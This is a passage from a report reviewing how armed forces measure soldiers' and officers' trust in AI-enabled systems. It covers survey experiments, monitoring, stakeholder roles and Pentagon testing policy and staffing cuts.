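Part of the gap may come from the study's design. The aviators gave one trust score for each trial but made separate choices about four tasks, so the score can't show why someone delegated tracking but kept communications in the same trial. Asking about trust in each task separately would be a fairer test. The study also had only 17 aviators. If each contributed one average trust score and one average rate of use, the correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Nobody could be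 hurt if the automation failed, so the aviators also had little reason to base their choices on trust.

Observed behavior and questionnaire answers can also differ because they were recorded at different times. A soldier who rejected a drone's advice after an early failure may have regained confidence before answering the questionnaire, and both records would then be accurate.

When a disagreement remains, testers can change one condition at a time to look for its cause. For a crew that reports low trust but keeps using a system, the tests might look like this:

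| Suspected cause | What testers could change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Give the crew fewer targets | They check or reject more advice |
| Orders | Make use optional for one session | They use the system less |
| Lack of an alternative | Provide a workable manual method | They switch to it |
| Habit | Warn them of a specific new fault | They act as before, even when the fault appears |

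If none of these changes makes a difference, the problem may be the questionnaire. The crew may have answered about their trust in the manufacturer, for example, while relying on a machine they had seen work. Interviewing them would be the quickest way to find out.

### Combining measures

Many researchers now recommend using several kinds of measure together. The Army Research Laboratory's 2022 toolkit, by Krausman and colleagues, combines questionnaires with measures of communication, gestures, facial expressions, heart rate and gaze, as Crowell and colleagues describe. It links these measures to particular events in a mission. A faster heartbeat means little by itself. But if it comes just after a robot turns towards its own infantry, and the operator also grabs the controls and later reports alarm, distrust becomes a much more likely explanation.

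Ficke and colleagues propose a framework for matching measures of trust to situations. For example, how close a person stands to a robot is a useful measure only if the two share a space. The distance soldiers keep from an armed robot beside them could be informative, provided their orders do not fix it. Ficke and colleagues also want measures of cooperation, because measuring whether people accept or override a machine treats it as a tool and misses much of what happens when people and machines depend on each other's work.

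Adding measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. An overloaded operator accepts more advice and checks less of it, and both look like growing trust. Averaging the two would make the false conclusion that trust has grown seem better supported. Overload also tends to raise the heart rate, which usually counts as a sign of distrust. When acceptance and heart rate both rise, testers have a reason to measure workload before concluding anything about trust.

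Users' speech may show trust that other measures miss. Crowell and colleagues found that soldiers used slightly fewer adjectives when they trusted the automation more (a correlation of −0.22). Soldiers who trusted the shared map to show what was happening may have felt less need to describe the situation to one another. The correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation, so adjective use could supplement other measures of trust but not replace them.

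A combination that works in one place may also fail in another. The same researchers used a program that estimates workload from the sound of a person's voice. Its developers had trained it partly on recordings from the Fort Carson exercise that Brewer and colleagues studied. Those recordings contained vehicle noise, so the researchers had to retrain the program for the simulator. Even after retraining, predictions of trust based on its workload estimates were off by 28 per cent on average.

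### Responsivity

Researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Maryland are studying how both the user and the AI system behave when they interact. *Advancing Trust in Human-Machine Systems*, from the University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS, describes the AI TEST project, which is led by Erin Chiou and Jamie Gorman of Arizona State and funded through ARLIS. The project centers on responsivity, which is how well an AI system anticipates people's needs, adapts to changing conditions and supports shared goals.

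Participants will write an intelligence report under pressure with the help of an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers will record what each participant does and how they communicate with the assistant to measure how person and machine come to depend on each other. They expect people to trust more responsive systems more, and expect this to improve the results. They have not yet announced findings.

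Responsivity could explain users' behaviour that reliability cannot. Two assistants might give equally accurate answers, but one might adjust when the analyst changes the question while the other keeps answering the old one. The analyst would have good reason to rely more on the first, and a tester who measured only accuracy would not see why.

An assistant can be pleasant to work with and still be wrong. One that anticipates which conclusion an analyst favours, and supplies evidence for it, would seem very responsive. ARLIS presents the project partly as a way to increase people's willingness to rely on AI, which is a benefit only when the AI is reliable. The project uses simulated documents, so its researchers can score the reports against a known answer. They could also include tasks in which a good assistant should disagree with the analyst, and check whether trust falls when the assistant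 wrongly agrees.

### Continuous monitoring of troops

Crowell and colleagues want to build systems that monitor a team's trust during a mission and step in when it becomes too high or too low. Much of the necessary information could come from ordinary software logs. For a target-recognition tool, a log could record the model version, each label, whether the analyst opened the image, how long the decision took, and the right answer once it was known.

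Such a log could reveal gradual changes that a yearly survey would miss. Suppose night-shift analysts open the image for 60 per cent of labels in their first week and 10 per cent in their fourth, although the model has not improved. Their supervisor should find out why, because the analysts may have become complacent or the shift may have lost half its staff.

Identifying individuals who overtrust a system is much harder. A hypothetical monitor might detect 80 per cent of them and wrongly flag 10 per cent of everyone else. If 50 of 1,000 users overtrust the system, the monitor would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 95, so about seven in ten warnings would be false. That error rate might be acceptable for a warning to look again, but it would not be for a mark on someone's service record. No published physiological research suggests that heart rate or skin conductance could currently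 do even this well.

#### Surveillance

The aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues gave written consent, and a review board approved the experiment. But soldiers whose issued equipment records every override may have no practical way to refuse. Heart signals recorded to measure trust may also show illness, fear or lack of sleep, and a commander could use them to decide who gets a promotion or a dangerous job.

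Armed forces could reduce these risks by keeping trust data away from the chain of command, deleting raw physiological signals quickly and reporting results only for groups. But group reporting offers little protection to a crew of seven. A military also can't easily promise that logs will never count against an operator, because after a strike on the wrong building, investigators would want to know who checked the target and for how long, and the victims' families would have a strong claim to that information.

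#### Changing behaviour under observation

Soldiers who know what a monitor counts may change what they do. If commanders treat overrides as a sign of reluctance, operators may let a doubtful action go ahead. If commanders count how often analysts open the source image, analysts may open it without examining it, and the log would then show careful checking even as the checking got worse.

Secret recording would avoid this at first, but soldiers who discovered it would have good reason to distrust both the system and the command that issued it. A better approach is to record the same information routinely in training and operations, tell users what it is for, and keep individual results out of their performance reviews. Testers could then compare ordinary days with days when they announce a trust evaluation. If analysts check twice as many labels on evaluation days, their behavior on those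 days is a poor guide to how they normally work.

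## Who can say what should be measured

Before testers log overrides or hand out questionnaires, someone has to decide which tasks, failures and conditions to ask about. Users seem the obvious people to consult, because they know the work and live with the results. But there is an argument that no single group of users can say concretely what to measure. It has four premises:

1. Users differ by rank, job and experience, so they want different things from a system.
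2. Many of them have not used the system in combat.
3. No user sees enough of a system's work to observe its rare failures.
4. Users are not the only people entitled to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Rank, job and experience

People judge a new system against what they have used before. MITRE (2024) describes a user who lost trust in an AI search tool because it treated Boolean operators, such as "and" and "or", more loosely than every older system the user knew. A colleague who had never learned those operators might not have noticed.

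Rank also affects how people see a machine, according to Razin and Alexander. Operators tend to see it as expendable, because until recently they did the same work with other equipment or by hand. Officers may value the advantage it could give their troops. Leaders often feel pressure to make a particular programme succeed, and may respond to repeated failures by spending more on it.

These general observations don't show which features of a system each group cares about. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has tested this with experiments.

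### The war-college experiment

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 high-quality responses containing more than 800 ratings. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) presents the full results.

He used a conjoint experiment, a method that varies several features of something at once to find out how much each one matters to people. Each officer read about a large war in which Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. A computer chose nine features of the technology at random:

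- whether it was based on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its autonomy
- how many civilians died
- how many soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

The officer rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5 for each of nine random combinations. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

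Because the features vary independently, comparing two averages isolates the effect of one feature. Across all the other features, ratings averaged 0.70 for technologies with maximum precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. Maximum precision therefore raised trust by 0.11, or 0.44 points on the original five-point scale. Researchers call this difference the average marginal component effect.

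| Type of factor | Comparison | Effect on trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Technical | Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Technical | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Operational | Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Operational | High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
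| Oversight | International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |

Officers also trusted shared control more than manual operation, so they did not want as little autonomy as possible. They trusted the technology more when it saved more soldiers, but they gave more weight to civilian deaths. Their trust did not clearly depend on where the technology was based or which other country had it.

Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result supports having some regulation rather than none.

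Civilian deaths may have had a large effect partly because they varied so widely across the scenarios, from 0–2 to more than a thousand, judging by one officer's comment. Precision varied only from moderate to maximum. A wider range usually produces a larger effect, so the table does not rank the features by importance.

The officers were also less sceptical than some of Lushenko's descriptions suggest. He concludes that they question the merits of working with AI, but most of the averages he reports are between 0.58 and 0.70, above the midpoint of 0.5. One exception is the average of 0.47 for technologies that killed the most civilians.

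The officers may not have been rating trust as Lushenko defines it, which is a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A weapon that kills many civilians may be working as expected, so officers who marked it down were probably judging whether it was acceptable. The 2026 article also presents the results as evidence about AI that advises on strategy, although the scenario described a technology used by forces in a war. The 2024 article describes the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield, which fits the scenario better.

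For someone choosing what to measure, the main limitation is that Lushenko chose the nine features. The ratings show how officers weigh those features, but not which ones they would have chosen themselves. No scenario mentioned battery life or the usefulness of warnings, for example, so officers would not have thought to rate either. An open question at the end partly makes up for this by letting officers explain their ratings.

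### Support without trust

Officers may also want the military to adopt a system they don't trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the two colleges that October, in which officers rated both their trust in an AI technology and their support for it. Four groups read scenarios that varied in whether the AI was used for tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. A fifth group read a scenario without these details.

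Trust was lower for strategic decisions than in the fifth group, by 18.8 per cent under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent under human oversight. Support was highest for tactical decisions under machine oversight, about 6.5 per cent above the fifth group. Officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls the mismatch a "trust paradox", and ANU's *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026) attributes it partly to the benefits people expect from AI.

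Lushenko offers another explanation in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke. He argues that military culture has taught senior officers to support technology they distrust, because their superiors call it decisive. But an officer could also reasonably support a technology to find out whether it deserves trust, or because an enemy is developing it. In either case, officers will give different answers when asked whether the Army should adopt a system and whether they trust it.

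### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets provided more than 4,000 ratings. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

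A test panel of new lieutenants might therefore accept an error rate that a panel of colonels would reject. It is unclear which panel would be right, because the colonels have seen more operations but the lieutenants may know more about software. Sparrow, a philosopher, warns against deferring to young people just because they grew up with digital technology. They may have learned from using it that old fears were groundless, or they may be too used to it to notice problems that their elders still see.

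Cadets don't represent all young soldiers either. In the aircraft-identification study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets and young civilians had almost the same overall score for trust in AI, but their answers to particular questions differed. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 26.6 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the difference may reflect three years of news about AI. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

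Differences between groups can also be smaller than the argument assumes. Lushenko found only limited variation by rank among the war-college officers, and he cites a study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers considered largely the same factors. Users seem to agree broadly that precision, human control and civilian lives matter, but they seem to disagree more about how much precision is enough.

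### Experience in combat

Most troops have not used a new system in combat, but some have now used AI there. The Army War College's War Room reports that AI has raised the accuracy of Ukraine's first-person-view drone strikes from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. Pilots who flew these drones before and after the change could probably describe in detail when the AI helps and when it loses a target. US staff have used the Maven targeting system in the war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues write that before that war, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

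Combat experience covers only the battles a person has fought. A Ukrainian pilot knows how a small drone behaves under Russian jamming, but not how an armed ground robot would behave in a jungle. Interviews with veterans can also make a system seem safer than it was, because crews whose equipment failed at the worst moment may be dead.

Users can learn some useful things about a system without taking it into combat. A soldier on a training exercise can tell that a robot is too heavy to lift over a wall or that its screen is too bright to use at night. Lack of combat experience is therefore a reason to question only some of what users say, particularly about how the system performs against an enemy, and to look for people who have used similar systems in combat.

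### Failures that users rarely see

Users notice frequent failures quickly. Razin and Alexander report that people cannot form initial trust in a system whose performance falls below a threshold of 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the task. Above that level, one person's experience soon stops being informative.

Pooling reports helps. If 500 soldiers each fly a drone 20 times, the chance that at least one of them encounters a failure that occurs once in 10,000 flights is about 63 per cent. But that soldier has to recognise the failure and report it. Soldiers would notice a crash, but might never learn that the drone had labelled a farmer 2 kilometres away as a fighter. The premise is strong for failures like this that users cannot see.

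Users can still be right to doubt a system whose failure rate they do not know. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no error rate to go on, but he discounted the alert. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he did so partly because he knew the system was new and untested. The Center doubts that he could have done the same if dozens of high-confidence alerts had arrived at once.

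### Who accepts the risk

Some people in the military would give users the final say on risk. An Air Force tester named Martinez said at a National Academies workshop that the end user ultimately assumes the risk and takes responsibility.

Users bear the risk if a system fails, which is a good reason to listen to them, but other people bear it too. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to engage an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. A survey of Patriot crews would have left out those soldiers, who depended on the system but didn't operate it. Civilians near a target have even less say in what is measured.

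Officers can also disagree with the law about how much civilian harm is acceptable. One of Lushenko's respondents would accept civilian deaths as long as the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. International humanitarian law prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attack that killed ten civilians and saved ten soldiers could be unlawful if it achieved nothing else of military value, so officers could not make the one-for-one rule the standard, even if many of them agreed with it.

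Individual users can also propose very different limits. Another of Lushenko's respondents wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from an autonomous strike system. Public Citizen reports that in 2023 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said a chatbot advising personnel on new battlefield technology should be right 99.999 per cent of the time. These limits would allow the weapon almost one mistake in 20 and the chatbot one in 100,000. At the rate of 1,000 targets a day reported from the start of Operation Epic Fury, 95 per cent accuracy would mean about 50 wrong targets a day. Neither man was setting a formal standard, but the difference suggests that experienced people may give confident figures without calculating harm.

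### What each group can contribute

The four premises support only the conclusion that no single group can supply the whole list of measures or decide by itself what results are good enough. They do not show that users have nothing concrete to say. One group often knows most about the things another group does not know.

Operators know the conditions they work in and can say which warnings would reach them in time to be useful. They can also explain behaviour that software can only record. A log would show that MITRE's user had abandoned the search tool, but only the user could explain that the tool's search operators were the problem. Commanders know what a mission needs and whom they would send if they had no machine. They are less well placed to judge a programme they have publicly supported.

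Engineers can supply failure rates, logs and a record of what each software update changed. In SERC's *Trusted AI Systems Engineering Challenge* (2025), seven university teams designed AI-assisted methods for guiding troops safely through a simulated minefield. All seven found it essential to write explicit requirements for trust and to involve users in designing around particular scenarios. The organisers listed evaluation with real operators as a later step. Engineers often work for the company that sells the system, and the Brennan Center notes that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake.

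Government testers can check engineers' figures in realistic trials. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental-testing office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) want testing to begin at the start of a system's life and happen more than once. But Razin and Alexander say testers rarely have access to a model's code and parameters. Testers also can only guess what a future enemy will do.

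Researchers can test whether a questionnaire measures trust, and whether users' trust falls when the system's performance does. They cannot determine from statistics which tasks matter in war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) also supports a role for technical expertise in making rules.

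Lawyers can say what the rules require and who must answer for a mistake. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A lawyer can explain that phrase but cannot work out from it how many seconds a soldier needs to judge a target.

Legislators can set limits on the public's behalf, require tests and pay for them, but they depend on the other groups for nearly all their facts. Their approval may also affect trust. Officers in Lushenko's conjoint study who endorsed congressional approval of AI rated their trust 0.14 higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

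### An armed robot as an example

Suppose that a platoon uses an armed four-legged robot, like those in the CaTE soldier study, to guard its flank at night. A model picks out people carrying weapons, and a soldier must approve every shot. Each group might ask for a different measure:

| Group | Measure it might ask for | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Share of breakdowns in which the robot gave at least ten seconds' warning | Mistakes the robot does not detect |
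| Commanders | Share of attacks on the flank stopped by the robot, compared with two soldiers doing the job | Harm outside the mission |
| Engineers | Wrong identifications per 1,000 people seen, by distance, light and software version | Whether the soldier catches them |
| Testers | Share of wrong identifications that ordinary soldiers reject at night under jamming | Conditions nobody staged |
| Researchers | How much soldiers' trust in each function changes when its performance changes | Whether the performance is good enough |
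| Lawyers | Share of shots for which records show who approved them and what that person saw | Whether the approval was wise |
| Legislators | Expected deaths of civilians and friendly troops per 1,000 missions, against an agreed limit | Why the deaths happen |

Only the researchers' measure is about trust itself, though the testers' measure records behaviour that depends on trust. The others cover how well the robot performs or whether people can be held to account, which is the evidence needed to judge whether the soldiers' trust is deserved.

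The groups also need one another to make their requests precise. Take the officer who wanted 95 per cent accuracy, and suppose that the robot sees 1,000 people, 50 of them armed enemies. Engineers can make it more or less ready to flag someone as an enemy:

| Setting | Enemies flagged (of 50) | Others flagged (of 950) | People labelled correctly | Flagged people who are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
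| Sensitive | 47 | 19 | 97.8% | 71% |
| Strict | 40 | 2 | 98.8% | 95% |

On the sensitive setting, the robot correctly labels 47 enemies and 931 others, or 97.8 per cent of everyone it sees. It passes the officer's test on that measure, but 19 of the 66 people it flags are not enemies. If the officer meant that 95 per cent of flagged people should be enemies, only the strict setting passes, so an engineer would have to ask which measure the officer meant.

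Neither reading determines which setting to use. The strict setting misses ten armed enemies instead of three, and those enemies may kill someone in the platoon. The sensitive setting puts 17 more people at risk of a mistaken shot and relies on tired soldiers to prevent it. Testers can find out how many of the 19 the soldiers would reject. Commanders and lawyers then have to decide what risk is acceptable, within any limits that legislators have set.

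### Plummer's case for operators

Morgan Plummer would give warfighters the first say in what should be measured. He is a former Army officer and Pentagon official who is now a policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit advocacy group. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025) argues that whoever defines "trustworthy" will determine what the Pentagon buys.

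If engineers define trust, Plummer expects investment to go to laboratory testing and protection against tampering, and the resulting systems to be secure but brittle. If lawyers and political appointees define it, he expects explanations and human approval steps that are better for assigning blame than for winning wars. Operators would judge a system by whether troops adopt it. Plummer thinks this kind of trust is the hardest to achieve but arguably the only kind that matters in combat, when people's lives depend on the machine.

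He worries that when these aims conflict, officials choose whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a programme review. He recalls advanced radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He writes that AI programmes can still get through most major reviews without meaningful input from operators.

Plummer proposes three changes. The Secretary of Defense would make the chief digital and AI officer a "trust arbiter", who could define operators' measures of trust, settle conflicts between those measures and technical and legal aims, and hold back programmes that operators lacked confidence in. Congress would require an operator trust assessment before an AI system entered production or operational use, with operators taking part early and repeatedly. Congress would give units money and authority to test AI in the field and send their criticism directly to the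 companies.

He wants operator trust to be measurable, and suggests four questions. Does the system work when communications are poor? Does it reduce the user's mental load? Can troops without an engineering degree connect it to other command-post systems? Does it fail gracefully or catastrophically?

These are good questions, but none of them is about whether operators trust the system. Operators can answer the one about mental load from experience, but engineers and testers have to answer the one about catastrophic failure, because operators may never have seen the system fail. Operators could distrust a system that does well on all four, or like one that does badly. Plummer's arbiter, however, would hold programmes back for lack of "demonstrated operator confidence", so his proposal contains two different tests, one of the system and one of its operators' attitudes.

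Adoption is also a doubtful standard for operators' trust. Troops may use a system because they were ordered to, and even the senior officers in Lushenko's second experiment supported some AI they did not trust.

### When operators and tests disagree

Razin and Alexander hold that each group needs its own evidence. Developmental testers need to see more of a system's inner workings than operators do, and regulators may need detailed explanations of its decisions. The public may care most about whether the software is fair, which could matter less to an operator during a mission. Razin and Alexander recommend assurance cases, in which developers combine evidence with arguments tailored to a particular audience to show that the remaining risks are manageable.

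Razin and Alexander's position is closer to Plummer's than it looks. They also want operators involved from the beginning, and say that operational testers cannot test a system without operators. Plummer calls technical and legal definitions "enabling" ones and would weigh the trust assessment against other criteria, such as cybersecurity. All three could agree that a system should not enter service if operators have shown that it does not work in the field.

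Plummer differs from Razin and Alexander on what should happen when operators' trust conflicts with the other evidence. Plummer treats operator trust as the decisive standard, so low trust could delay a system that had passed its tests. Razin and Alexander want trust to match trustworthiness, so they would first ask whether the operators were wrong. If operators were confident in a system that had failed a safety test, Plummer's article leaves it unclear whether the arbiter could approve it. Razin and Alexander would treat that confidence as overtrust and a reason for concern.

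Past cases give reasons to doubt that operators' distrust should be enough to block a system, or that their trust should be enough to approve it. Pilots at first had only moderate trust in the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which later saved lives, and a strict trust requirement might have delayed it. Plummer could reply that pilots' complaints helped to improve the system, and that repeated assessments would have recorded their growing trust. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are harder for him to answer, because the crews had been trained to trust the system, so their confidence would not have been a safe reason to approve it.

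Whether a system met an operator trust requirement would also depend on who was on the panel. Suppose the requirement is that 70 per cent of the panel say they would use the system under fire. Suppose also that 80 per cent of junior soldiers and 60 per cent of senior ones would say so. A panel with 70 per cent junior soldiers would approve the system with 74 per cent in favour, but a panel with 40 per cent junior soldiers would reject the same system with 68 per cent in favour. The arbiter would have to fix the panel's composition in advance, because otherwise whoever selected the members could determine the result.

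The arbiter may not be neutral, either. The chief digital and AI officer's organisation helps the services buy AI, so the officer would be judging products it had helped them buy. But Plummer is right that responsibility is currently scattered among several offices, and all of them can approve a system that operators don't want.

Evidence could settle part of the disagreement, though not how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Researchers could follow a dozen or more systems from their first trials into service, record operators' trust and the test results before each system was fielded, and see which better predicted later accidents, mission results and voluntary use. If operators' doubts pointed to failures that the tests had missed, Plummer's case for giving those doubts great weight would be much stronger. If the doubts mostly faded with familiarity while the systems stayed the same,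 as may have happened with some F-16 pilots, low trust would more often be a reason to improve training than to stop a programme.

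## Using trust measures in testing, purchasing and fielding

Armed forces would use a trust measure to help make four decisions: whether to field a system, how to train its users, how much authority to give it, and when to withdraw it. None of these can rest on trust alone. Operators' confidence or doubt becomes useful once a decision-maker can set it beside a record of how the system performs. For fielding, the possibilities look roughly like this:

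| | Operators expect it to work | Operators doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| It works in tests | Field it and keep checking | Find out whether the cause is poor training, bad controls or a fault the tests missed |
| It fails in tests | Hold it back and tell operators where it fails | Repair or drop it; reassuring operators would do harm |

A tester who looked only at trust scores would approve both systems in the first column, including the one that fails.

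Trainers need separate trust scores for different tasks and conditions. If a platoon trusts its drone equally with and without jamming, an exercise in which jamming makes the drone fail might help, but a lecture on the drone's merits will not. To decide how much authority to give the machine, a commander needs to know which actions operators would leave to it and how well it has performed those actions alone.

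Trust measures are harder to use in deciding whether to withdraw a system than in testing, purchasing or fielding it. A sudden fall in trust is a good reason to inspect a system, because soldiers may have noticed a fault before the engineers did. It is a weaker reason to withdraw the system, because news of one crash can lower trust across a battalion that has had no trouble of its own. Falling performance with steady trust is more dangerous than a sudden fall in trust, because users who haven't noticed a problem won't report it.

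### What the Pentagon requires and advises

Most of what the Pentagon has published on operators' trust is non-binding advice. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) distinguishes the Pentagon's instructions and manuals, which set requirements, from its guidebooks, which add detail.

The firmest rules are in Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, which the department revised in January 2023. It requires human judgment over the use of force, realistic testing, new tests after software changes, controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators", and training that teaches operators and commanders what the weapon can and cannot do. It does not set a level of trust that operators must reach. A tester could still use a trust measure to check whether the training had worked, by seeing whether operators expect less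 of the weapon in conditions where it performs worse.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 made "warfighter trust" one of its six tenets. Its goal was for operators to have "justified confidence" in AI. The tenet called for training and a testing framework that combined "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback". An algorithm confidence metric is the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

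The Pathway's second aim was faster adoption, which the department expected responsible AI to bring about by overcoming hesitancy, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The two aims are compatible when a system is good and its users are too wary. But when users hesitate for good reason, overcoming their hesitancy makes their confidence less justified.

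In 2024 the Chief Digital and AI Office published four testing frameworks, covering models, systems integration, human-systems integration (how people and AI work together) and operational testing. The subtitle of the human-systems framework, "What to Consider in a Test & Evaluation Strategy", suggests that it is advisory, so a test team can consider something and then leave it out.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) names calibrated trust among the areas where testing "will be critical to avoid costly rework". According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs can be unpredictable and a small change in the input can alter the result. Developers also change the systems quickly, so testers cannot safely generalise from one test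 to the next. The guidebook therefore recommends involving testers from the start of development. It leaves emerging problems in testing generative AI to later editions, although chat assistants are the AI that most military personnel now use.

CaTE published a guidebook on 11 April 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), it recommends ways to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that include machine-learning models, with an emphasis on "system trustworthiness and operator trust". However, these weapons are only a small share of the systems in which soldiers might misplace their trust.

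### The 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a strategy that changed the context for this advice (Department of War, 2026). In it, he listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

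The memo does not revoke any of the five documents by name, but it orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy.

| Document | Kind | Position under the 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding policy | Not revoked by the strategy, though the board's power to waive non-statutory rules appears to reach it |
| Responsible AI Pathway (2022) | Plan that assigns tasks to offices | GAO still treated it as current in October 2026 |
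| Human-systems framework (2024) | Advice | CDAO still listed it in July 2026 |
| Developmental testing guidebook (2025) | Advice | Not revoked by the strategy |
| CaTE guidebook (2025) | Advice | Not revoked by the strategy |

The last three documents are advisory, so people can ignore them without a waiver. In practice, their use depends on whether people have the time and incentive to follow them. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

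The strategy is a reasonable way to fix faults that users notice, but it does little for the rare or invisible failures that formal testing exists to find. Hegseth wanted to put AI in operators' hands, collect their feedback "within days not years" and release improvements. F-16 pilots' complaints led to improvements in the ground-collision avoidance system in much this way, and a slow approval process can deprive testers of the real users they need.

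Success in war can also make testing seem unnecessary. In testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) cited Operation Epic Fury as proof that AI-enabled warfighting works, and said that what remained was to extend it to more than three million users. But a campaign can succeed even if one of its tools fails in ways nobody has counted. Judging whether those users trust AI appropriately still requires finding out whether it works for each task.

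The department's reporting lines add to the difficulty. In August 2025 the department placed the Chief Digital and AI Office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also sponsors CaTE and published the developmental testing guidebook. The strategy put the same under secretary in charge of setting up the Barrier Removal Board. One official is therefore responsible for most of the advice on calibrated trust and for removing tests that cause delays.

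Few people are available to argue for the advice. The Chief Digital and AI Office's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. The military services do most of the detailed work themselves, but GAO found problems with collaboration as well as staffing. It recommended that the office define roles in the forum where the services are supposed to settle such issues.

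### Cuts to the operational test office

Operational tests are a good place to measure trust because typical users are already working with the system in realistic conditions. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests for the Pentagon's weapon programmes. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included the failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, and required it to report to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense.

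In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. The order reduced the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

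GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, the office had regained some posts and had about half its original number. Cyber testing had almost as many posts as before, while land warfare, which would include armed ground robots, had about a quarter as many.

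The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. Even so, GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren and other members of the armed services committees, which cites the audit, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, as of February 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Auditors had heard concerns that the services might be using that route and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing. AI projects that take a fast route could therefore reach troops without an independent assessment of how those troops use them.

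The reorganisation ended the test office's support from contractor staff at the Institute for Defense Analyses. This may matter as much for trust measurement as the lost posts, because the institute's researchers developed the TOAST questionnaire and wrote much of the advice to testers on what trust is. Staff in the test office also lost access to the institute's central store of test data for about two months. The letter's signatories complained that by the end of July 2026 the department had taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its website. Their removal makes it harder for outsiders to compare soldiers' confidence in a weapon with its record.

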